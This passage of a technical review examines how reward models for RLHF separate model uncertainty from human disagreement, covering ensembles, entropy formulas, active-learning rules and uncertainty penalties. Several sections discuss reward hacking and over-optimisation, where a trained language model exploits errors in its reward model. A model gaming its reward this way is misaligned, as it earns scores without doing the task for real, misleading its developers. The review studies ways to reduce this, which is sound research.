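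Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels to simulate aleatoric uncertainty. The average overlap rose as the share of reversed labels approached one half, then fell again as the model learned the opposite preference. Total uncertainty should follow this pattern, but the result doesn't show that the predicted spreads changed. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with 10%, 25% and 50% of labels reversed at random would learn score gaps of about 2.2, 1.1 and 0 for pairs that people otherwise agree on. With standard deviations fixed at 1, those gaps alone would give overlaps of 0.55, 0.86 and 1.

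Sun and colleagues fault an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models for not following this pattern. But they measured the ensemble's uncertainty by the spread between its members, which should reflect model uncertainty. If the spread closely tracked label noise, it would be a worse measure of model uncertainty.

The test of epistemic uncertainty compared the chat pairs in RewardBench with five unfamiliar datasets, which cover mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. The overlap was higher on the unfamiliar data. However, each dataset's overlap is an average between its own responses, so it also depends on how much those responses differ in quality. The model chose the better response in 96% of the chat pairs, which suggests that many of them differ clearly. A fairer test would compare familiar and unfamiliar pairs with similar differences in quality.

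The overlap rises both with inconsistent labels and with unfamiliar inputs, so a developer can't tell from a high value whether more labels would help. Using the means and standard deviations separately wouldn't solve this, because the model learns from forced choices, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices identify only the average preference.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents the two sources of uncertainty in different parts of one model. Random variables for each response represent ambiguity in preferences, and a probability distribution over the final layer's weights represents model uncertainty. The predicted preference averages over both, so a developer would have to vary the weights and the response variables separately to estimate each source.

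### Separate training paths

The abstract of *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes real disagreement about values, which developers should preserve, from uncertainty due to having too few labels. The paper proposes a "credal disjoint-head model", which learns the average preference and an approximate measure of how widely preferences vary.

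"Credal" refers to credal sets, which *A Credal Extension of Independent Choice Logic* (2018) defines as convex sets of probability distributions, from which upper and lower bounds can be calculated. For example, a model could estimate that between 40% and 80% of annotators prefer the encouraging comment on a poem. A range of 49% to 51% would instead indicate high confidence that annotators are evenly split.

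The two outputs learn on separate gradient paths, which prevents the interference that can occur when outputs share weights and an update that improves one disturbs the other. Separate paths can't add information that the labels lack, though. With binary labels, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first response, so an estimate of the average preference already determines the variance. A second output can add information if the labels are graded or linked to annotators.

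The abstract reports three tests without giving figures. On synthetic data with known true values, the model ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than a baseline and recovered aleatoric uncertainty about as well. On contested items from HelpSteer3, its two estimates were less correlated than the baseline's. The third test, a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, examined a rule for choosing between collecting more labels and preserving the disagreement. The rule's choices went in the predicted direction.

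The synthetic test is the best evidence of the three because it compares the estimates with known values. The HelpSteer3 result is weaker evidence because a drop in accuracy can also lower the correlation between two estimates. For example, if two estimates are identical, adding independent noise to each, with the same variance as the original estimate, lowers their correlation from 1 to 0.5.

A simulation with held-out annotators could provide stronger evidence on real data. Researchers could hide some annotators' labels, apply the rule, and then reveal the hidden labels. If the rule works, those labels should change the estimated preference more on items it marked for more annotators than on items where it preserved the disagreement.

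### What would count as separation

Estimates of model uncertainty and human disagreement should be somewhat correlated, because the same number of labels leaves more uncertainty about pairs on which annotators are more divided. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response, the share among $n$ randomly chosen annotators has a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/n$. With four labels, this is 0.0625 for an evenly split pair and 0.0225 for a pair that splits 90 to 10. To estimate the share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a developer needs 100 labels for the evenly split pair and 36 for the other.

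Even perfect estimates of model uncertainty and human disagreement can be perfectly correlated. If every pair has four labels and the model learns about each pair only from those four, the sampling variance is always a quarter of the label variance, so the model is more uncertain about pairs with more disagreement. The correlation weakens only if pairs have different numbers of labels or if the model learns about some pairs from similar ones. For example, an evenly split pair with 40 labels has a sampling variance of 0.00625, which is lower than that of a 90–10 pair with four.

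A better test changes one source of uncertainty and checks both estimates. Collecting more labels from the same population should reduce ignorance but leave disagreement unchanged. For the evenly split pair, going from four to 16 labels cuts the sampling variance of the average label from 0.0625 to 0.0156, while the variance of an individual label stays at 0.25. Lail's dice experiment passed this kind of test, but neither Lou and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report varying the number of labels per pair.

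Researchers who run the test must correct for small-sample bias. If they estimate the label variance as $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share among $n$ labels, the estimate averages only $p(1-p)(1-1/n)$. For an evenly split pair, that average is 0.125 with two labels, 0.19 with four and 0.23 with 16, so disagreement would seem to grow as labels accumulate. Multiplying the estimate by $n/(n-1)$ removes the bias.

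They should also change the disagreement while keeping the number of labels the same, for example by recruiting annotators with more varied tastes. Estimated disagreement should then rise substantially, while estimated ignorance should rise only by the small amount the sampling formula predicts. Reversing labels at random is easier, but it adds noise, so it can't show whether a model detects persistent disagreement.

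### When the entropy formula counts ignorance as disagreement

The usual formula for ensembles measures aleatoric uncertainty as the mean entropy of the members' predictions and epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the interpretation of these two terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

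Wimmer and colleagues consider a model that has no information about a yes-or-no outcome and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Total uncertainty is 1 bit. The mean entropy is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. For preference labels, the formula would thus attribute 72% of the uncertainty to variation among labels before the model had been trained on any. If the model has information that annotators are unanimous, but none about which response they prefer, mutual information is 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the model has the least information, but mutual information, the formula's measure of epistemic uncertainty, is higher for the model that excludes split votes.

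Mutual information measures how much knowing the true share would help to predict the next label, so it is a mistake to treat it as a general measure of ignorance. Knowing the share lets someone predict the next label if annotators are unanimous, but not if they split 50–50.

Wimmer and colleagues also argue that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty depend on what the model has learned so far. A model that has learned nothing about a pair provides no information about where the true entropy lies between 0 and 1 bit. Its estimate of 0.72 bits is an average over the possible values, so it is only a guess, and more labels will change it.

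This affects the test that adds labels, because the estimate of disagreement for a single pair should change as the model learns about that pair, while the average over many pairs should stay level. Suppose the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that starts from this assumption is given $n$ labels per pair. Its estimates, measured with variance instead of entropy, are as follows.

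| Labels per pair | Average ignorance | Average label variance | Label variance after unanimous labels | Label variance after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.167 | 0.119 | 0.214 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 0.237 |

Average ignorance falls by two thirds after four labels, while average label variance stays the same. The estimates for unanimous and split pairs move apart because the model is learning which pairs are contested. But for any fixed number of labels $n$, the estimates of ignorance and label variance are perfectly correlated across pairs, because ignorance equals label variance divided by $n+2$. A model like this would fail a test that requires low correlation but pass the test based on adding labels.

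The average estimated disagreement stays level only if the initial assumption is right. If annotators are nearly unanimous on most real pairs, a model that starts by treating all shares as equally likely will overestimate disagreement at first, and its average estimate will fall as labels accumulate. A fall in the test would therefore suggest that the disagreement estimate included some of the model's uncertainty.

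### Evidence from classification

The largest tests of separation come from image classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods and compared them on two standard image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles and dropout, produce a distribution of predictions to which the entropy formula applies. The rank correlation between their aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

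Mucsányi and colleagues recognise that some correlation between the two quantities is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer training examples of the kinds of images people find ambiguous. To measure it, they correlated disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates from another formula, the Bregman decomposition. This correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute correlations above 0.78 to flaws in the formulas.

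That limit may be well below the unavoidable correlation between the true quantities. Measurement errors in either quantity weaken a correlation, and the human disagreement scores also have many ties. Even as predictors of human disagreement, nearly all methods reached correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46, so 0.45 is close to the highest value in the benchmark.

The benchmark's direct tests are more convincing. To test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary images with artificially corrupted ones and checked whether the estimates were higher for the corrupted images. An ensemble with several output heads on a shared network was the best of the twelve methods when the researchers could choose how to turn its predictions into an uncertainty score. When they used the entropy formula's two estimates instead, it did no better than an ordinary single network, even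 though the formula's epistemic estimate should suit this task.

One pair of estimates did have a low correlation, 0.15, between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images, and its estimates were uncorrelated with human disagreement. Its lead came partly from training on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and disappeared when the researchers made the corruptions more severe.

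Developers could measure how far a new response's embedding lies from those in a reward model's training data. This would detect unfamiliar inputs but miss model uncertainty about familiar ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method, which measures this kind of distance, couldn't predict which ordinary images a classifier was more likely to get wrong. Similarly, a reward model trained on thousands of poems with one label each may still be unable to predict how opinion splits on a new poem, even though the poem is a familiar kind of input.

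Image labels are also less subjective than preferences. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied texts that annotators had labeled for moral concerns, such as fairness, or values, such as honesty. They compared an ensemble of five language models trained on majority votes with a single model trained on soft labels. For each approach, the table gives the rank correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the human labels.

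| Texts | Ensemble, majority votes | Single model, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments labeled for values | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reddit posts labeled for moral concerns | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Tweets labeled for moral concerns | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Soft labels gave the higher correlation on all three datasets, although the difference for tweets was small compared with the variation between training runs. The ensemble's uncertainty also correlated with human disagreement to some extent, even though its training labels included only the majority answer, possibly because the majority answer is hard to predict for texts that people disagree about.

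Both models were also uncertain for reasons other than human disagreement. Falk and Lapesa found that features of the text, mainly its complexity and emotional tone, explained about 3% of the variation in human disagreement about values but 5% to 16% of the variation in the models' entropy. On Reddit posts, models trained on the distribution of human labels often remained uncertain where annotators agreed. The study did not divide each model's entropy into two parts, so it can't show whether the excess uncertainty was ignorance that an epistemic estimate would have detected.

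### Whether the boundary is fixed

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be hard to separate partly because the boundary between them depends on the model's inputs. Wimmer and colleagues list inputs with too little information to explain the outcome as one cause of aleatoric uncertainty. But developers choose the inputs, and adding one, such as the annotator's identity, can make some of that variation predictable. Recording the time of day might explain some of a tired annotator's slips, and a follow-up question might reveal that two people had read the prompt differently. With enough detail about each person and occasion, perhaps nothing would remain unexplained. On this argument, an estimate of either uncertainty is incomplete without a list of the model's inputs.

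Developers can answer this by setting the boundary according to the data they could collect. If $D$ is the data they have and $S$ is the data that a particular source could provide, the reducible part of the uncertainty about a label $Y$ is

$$R_S = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D, S) \mid D\big].$$

In the earlier example with two types of annotator, 60% of people prefer encouraging comments, 40% prefer blunt ones, and each label matches the person's type 80% of the time. The variance of a label from an unknown person is 0.246. If the developer already knows these shares and can only collect more anonymous labels, none of that variance is reducible. If the developer can ask the same person about enough other poems, 0.086 is reducible and the remaining 0.16 is noise.

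Two developers with the same model can therefore correctly report different amounts of epistemic uncertainty, so published figures are hard to compare unless the developers name the data source. Tying the figure to a data source also makes it testable, because a developer can collect the extra data for a sample of pairs and check whether the variance falls by $R_S$ on average.

The argument also applies less to disagreement among people than to uncertainty about a label, because the variance between annotators in the example stays at 0.086 whatever information about them the model is given. That variance depends on who the annotators are and how the question is worded, but developers can choose both before they collect labels.

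## Tests in use: choosing labels and training language models

If developers can estimate how much of a reward model's uncertainty would go away with more data, they can use that estimate to choose which pairs to label next and to decide how far to trust a score in training. If they mistake human disagreement for this kind of uncertainty, they waste labels on pairs that people disagree about and can steer the language model away from responses that some people like.

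### Choosing pairs by total uncertainty or by mutual information

In active learning, a model's predictions determine which examples people label next. The simplest rule picks the pairs with the highest total uncertainty, meaning those with a predicted probability nearest to 0.5. Suppose the model is an ensemble, and the pool has 300 pairs on which it has correctly learned that annotators split evenly and 700 on which half its members predict 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for each of the 300 pairs and 0.97 bits for each of the 700, so a budget of 300 labels goes entirely to the first group. Those labels match the even split the model had already learned, so its predictions stay at 0.5. If the rule allows further labels on the same pairs, it will pick them again.

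Mutual information is 0 for the contested pairs and 0.30 bits for the other 700. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) ranks pairs by mutual information, so it uses the whole budget on those 700. The "disagreement" in its name is between members of the ensemble, not between people.

A new label can be much more useful for one pair than for another, even when the model makes the same prediction for both. A model that starts by treating all shares as equally likely will predict 0.5 both for a pair with no labels and for a pair with 100 evenly split labels. One more label reduces the expected squared error of the estimated share by 0.028 for the unlabeled pair, but by only about 0.00002 for the other.

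Contested pairs are common enough for this to matter. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between annotators on preference data. If every pair were equally contested, even a model that predicted the exact share of annotators preferring each response would have 0.60 to 0.85 bits of total uncertainty per pair.

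### Why mutual information alone saved no labels

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble did no better than random selection because its members were too similar. Melo and colleagues point to another problem: developers collect labels in large batches, and the selection rule fills each batch with near-duplicates.

Suppose an ensemble scores two pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. In each pair, half the members give the first summary a 0.95 probability of being preferred and half give it 0.05, and the same members favour the first summary in both pairs. Each pair has 0.71 bits of mutual information by itself. But a label on one pair also shows which members are more likely to be right about the other, so the second label adds only 0.17 bits. A rule that scores each pair separately counts 0.71 bits for both and overestimates how much the two labels provide together.

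Melo and colleagues therefore add a term for the variety of the prompts. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest value of

$$I(x,A,B) + \beta\,\hat H\big(X_{\text{train}} \cup \{x\}\big),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $\hat H$ estimates the entropy of the prompts chosen so far together with the new prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The entropy estimate uses distances between prompts in the embedding space of a language model. A prompt far from those already chosen raises it, and a near-copy adds little. After each choice, the method updates the entropy term before it picks the next pair in the batch. Disagreement among annotators can't inflate this term, because it depends only on the prompts.

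The BAL-PM experiments used human preferences between summaries and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The pool and starting set together had 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so a batch could easily repeat prompts. About 30% of each batch that BALD selected repeated a prompt, while BAL-PM's batches had almost no repeats until it began to run out of new prompts.

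BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on held-out Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text absent from the training data. BALD reduced the number of labels needed on the news articles but not on the Reddit posts, even with larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. With these models, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection.

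The savings are good evidence for combining mutual information with variety, and an ablation found that both terms contribute. But the savings are relative to random selection, so they don't measure the value of separating ignorance from disagreement. Measuring that would require comparing mutual information with total uncertainty while keeping the variety term unchanged. A separate ablation in the paper addresses the type of uncertainty.

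Melo and colleagues warn that the variety term may also lead their method to give high scores to nonsensical prompts, because such prompts can be scattered widely through the embedding space. The model would learn little that a developer needs from labels on these prompts.

### Asking more people, or the same person again

If several annotators can label the same pair, the developer also has to decide when to collect another label. *ActiveLab* (2023), a method for classification, chooses between labeling a new example and relabeling one that already has a label. It treats annotations as noisy and estimates a consensus label for each example.

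Seeking consensus makes sense if the disagreement is noise. If people have real differences of opinion, it takes the most labels when they are almost evenly split. The result matters least in those cases, because about half the population prefers the other response whichever one wins. For a majority vote to identify the more popular response 95% of the time, a pair that splits 60–40 needs about 65 labels, and one that splits 52–48 needs about 1,700.

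Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied which examples need several annotators when disagreement may be legitimate. According to *ACTOR* (2023), they used a model with a single output for all annotators and improved on learning without active selection. *ACTOR* gives each annotator a separate output layer and reports an advantage over standard active learning with a single-output model. Because this changes both the model and the uncertainty estimate, the result doesn't show how much a better estimate helps on its own.

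A model of individual annotators also lets the developer choose whom to ask. In the earlier example with two types of annotator, a newcomer's first label reduces the model's uncertainty about that person by 0.030 on average. After the person has given three labels favoring encouragement, a fourth label can reduce it by at most 0.004.

Mutual information ranks contested pairs low once the model has learned about them, whether annotators hold firm views or answer at random. A developer who needs to distinguish firm views from random answers should spend a small part of the budget on repeat labels for a sample of these pairs. Such a sample would also help in applying the credal model's rule for choosing between collecting more labels and preserving disagreement, which its developers tested in a simulation.

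### What an uncertainty penalty does to a contested response

In reinforcement learning, a language model can learn to produce responses whose scores are too high by mistake. A common safeguard replaces each score with the mean minus a multiple of the uncertainty, for example

$$\tilde r = \mu - \lambda\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. What this does to a contested response depends on which variance the developer puts into the formula.

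Suppose there are three comments on an amateur poem. The first is blunt. Half of readers would score it 4 and half would score it 0, and the reward model has learned this. The second is written in verse, which is unfamiliar to the reward model. Readers agree about it, but half the ensemble's members predict 4 and half predict 0. The third is bland, and everybody scores it 1.5. The table uses $\lambda = 0.25$.

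| Comment | Mean score | Variance between people | Variance between members | Score after penalty on both | Score after penalty on ignorance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| In verse | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bland | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the developer penalises variance from both model uncertainty and reader disagreement, the blunt comment and the one in verse get the same score, and training favours the bland comment. If the developer penalises only model uncertainty, training favours the blunt one. More labels would settle whether the comment in verse deserves 4 or 0 and remove its penalty. The penalty for disagreement would remain on the blunt comment, because the readers would still disagree.

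Lowering the score of a contested response is often right when annotators disagree about harm. If half of them think an answer about medicine doses is useful and half think it could injure someone, a more cautious answer is only slightly worse for the first group and may prevent a serious injury. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread of scores in this way. They ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each response's scores, which reduced the number of successful jailbreaks.

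The same deduction suppresses minority tastes when readers disagree about style. If a share $p$ of readers score a comment 4 and the rest score it 0, its mean is $4p$ and its variance is $16p(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the penalised score is $4p^2$, so the comment keeps a fraction $p$ of its mean. A comment that 90% of readers like falls from 3.6 to 3.24, while one that 25% like falls from 1 to 0.25. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, length was the most common cause of conflicting labels. A penalty on all disagreement would push a language model towards answers of a length that few people object to, even for users who would gladly say what they want.

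### Ensemble penalties and the errors members share

Researchers first used these penalties on ensembles to limit over-optimisation, in which a language model's scores improve more than its responses do. Gao and colleagues (2023) had found that as training continues, scores from the reward model used in training diverge from those of a stronger reward model, which stands in for human judgement.

Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* reports that the last two, which are more cautious, reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, but noted that ensemble members can fail in the same way. They also reported that the lowest score can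 work worse than the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members are too correlated.

None of the three rules can detect an error that all members share. Suppose annotators tended to prefer longer answers, and every member learned to give extra points for length. If all of them overrate a padded answer by 3 points, the variance between them is 0, so there is no penalty. The lowest score is also 3 points too high. Training then rewards padding just as it would with a single reward model.

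The three rules use only the spread between ensemble members, with no separate term for differences between people. The comparison shows that caution about this spread can help, but it doesn't test whether estimating human disagreement separately from model uncertainty works better than combining the two.

### One formula for cautious scores

*A Unifying Lens* derives all three rules from one formula. It treats a response's reward as a distribution instead of a number, and imagines an adversary who can replace that distribution with a worse one. The adversary pays a cost proportional to the KL divergence between the two. The resulting score is

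$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the distribution increases and the score approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the score approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution, the score is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so the variance penalty is a special case with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

For the blunt comment, the formula with $\beta = 2$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.25$, gives 1.13, close to the 1 in the table. The adversary's distribution puts 88% of the weight on a score of 0. If the original distribution represents a model's ignorance, this is caution about the chance that the comment is bad, but if it represents a population, the formula weights the half of readers who dislike the comment as if they were 88%.

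A variance penalty can even reverse a preference that every reader shares. Suppose 70% of readers score a comment 2 and 30% score it 10, so all of them rate it above the bland comment at 1.5. The first comment has a mean of 4.4 and a variance of 13.44, so with $\lambda = 0.25$ its penalised score is 1.04, and training favours the bland comment. The full formula gives 2.70, which preserves the readers' order. *A Unifying Lens* describes the same fault in ensembles, where the variance penalty can push a score below that of every member.

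Even so, the paper recommends the variance version by default, because a small ensemble gives little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. With five members, the variance estimate itself has a relative error of about 71%, so two equally uncertain responses can get very different penalties.

The paper also derives a formula that raises uncertain scores, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which gives the blunt comment a score of 2.87. The authors prefer the cautious version to prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward model. That reason justifies lowering a score when the reward model may be wrong, but not when its estimate is reliable and people simply disagree about the response.

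*A Unifying Lens* is purely theoretical and works with a single distribution, so it doesn't compare separate and combined estimates. It requires the variance to track epistemic uncertainty, which in effect assumes that someone has already separated that uncertainty from human disagreement.

### Weighting the drift penalty by variance

Banerjee and colleagues leave the score alone and change the penalty for drifting from the original language model. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives response $y$ and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability, training maximises the average of

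$$\hat R(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

This also makes responses with uncertain scores rarer. Suppose the original model gives each of two comments half the time, and the two have equal scores but variances of 1 and 4. The objective is highest when the trained model gives the comment with variance 4 only 26% of the time.

The paper's closed-form solution, in which $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\hat R/\beta\sigma^2)$, can't be exact, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which language model is best but does change the one this formula gives. In the example, the formula would leave the split at 50–50 if both scores were 0, and would favour the more uncertain comment if both were negative.

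Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with a new penalty based on the variance across their ensemble of ten reward models, and 80 times with the ordinary penalty. A larger reward model then judged the results. The average scores, 0.34 and 0.31 respectively, were not significantly different, but the share of runs that ended up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5% with the new penalty.

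Six other experiments used predicted disagreement among people instead, drawing the training reward for each text at random from a language model's range of aesthetic scores for it. The share of runs worse than the original fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The underlying differences in quality were tiny. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the reported shares imply that ordinary training raised the average score by only 0.02 to 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 100.

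In these six experiments, the researchers also assumed that disagreement is noise. They took the midpoint of the range as the true reward, so a text that half of readers love and half dislike counts the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. A penalty that removed every divisive text could therefore do well on this measure, even though it would fail the readers who loved those texts.

Each experiment uses either the ensemble's variance or simulated disagreement. The results show that weighting by variance can make training more consistent, but not that separating the two sources of uncertainty helps, because no experiment compares penalizing one source with penalizing both.

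In a simulation by Banerjee and Gopalan, the weighting made more difference when the variance differed widely between responses. With variances between 3 and 100, it reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04. With variances between 70 and 100, it reduced the standard deviation only from 0.14 to 0.12, because a nearly constant variance just makes the ordinary drift penalty stronger. If a developer adds ignorance and disagreement together, the source that varies more between responses will therefore have more influence on what the language model learns, and on questions of taste that source could easily be disagreement.

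### Discounting by ensemble spread and annotator spread

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses both sources in one rule. It divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a term that grows with the ensemble's standard deviation $\sigma_m$ and the annotators' standard deviation $\sigma_h$:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 2 and both weights to 0.5, so the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$ and depends only on the sum of the spreads. The blunt comment and the one in verse would again both get $2/3$, less than the bland comment's 1.5.

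The experiments used only simulated annotators and no language models. In the main test, an agent moves around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares offer a reward of 4 that doesn't reflect the true objective. On the smallest grid, an ordinary learning agent visited the trap 16.2 times on average. Discounting the reward by the annotators' spread alone reduced this to 9, discounting by the ensemble's spread alone reduced it to 4, and using both reduced it to about 0. Estimating both spreads without discounting the reward only reduced it to 13.5.

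This ablation shows that each spread adds something to the other, but the experiment's design made that result likely. According to the paper's appendix, the three simulated annotators report the true reward plus random noise, and one of them is much noisier on the traps. The typical standard deviation between annotators is about 0.61 on a trap and 0.22 elsewhere, so their disagreement marks the squares the agent should avoid. If the annotators do report the true reward, their average rating would also reveal the traps, but the rule uses only the spread.

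The paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It defines the alignment gap as the difference between observed and true returns and reports a gap of 3.2 for its method, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. For the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, one table lists 10 trap visits by this method and another lists 274.

Most importantly for separating model uncertainty from human disagreement, these grids have no square that is worth visiting but that annotators disagree about. Penalising disagreement therefore never makes the agent do worse, so these tests could not show any advantage from a rule that treated the two differently.

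A developer could train one language model with a penalty on total variance and another with a penalty on ignorance alone, using the same reward model and adjusting the multipliers so that the average penalty is equal. A fair comparison needs both contested responses that some people value and unfamiliar responses that turn out to be bad. People with different known tastes would then judge the outputs. If the reward model separates ignorance from disagreement, the penalty on ignorance should do better on matters of style. The penalty on total variance might do better on prompts about possible harm, so an average over both kinds of prompt could hide both differences.
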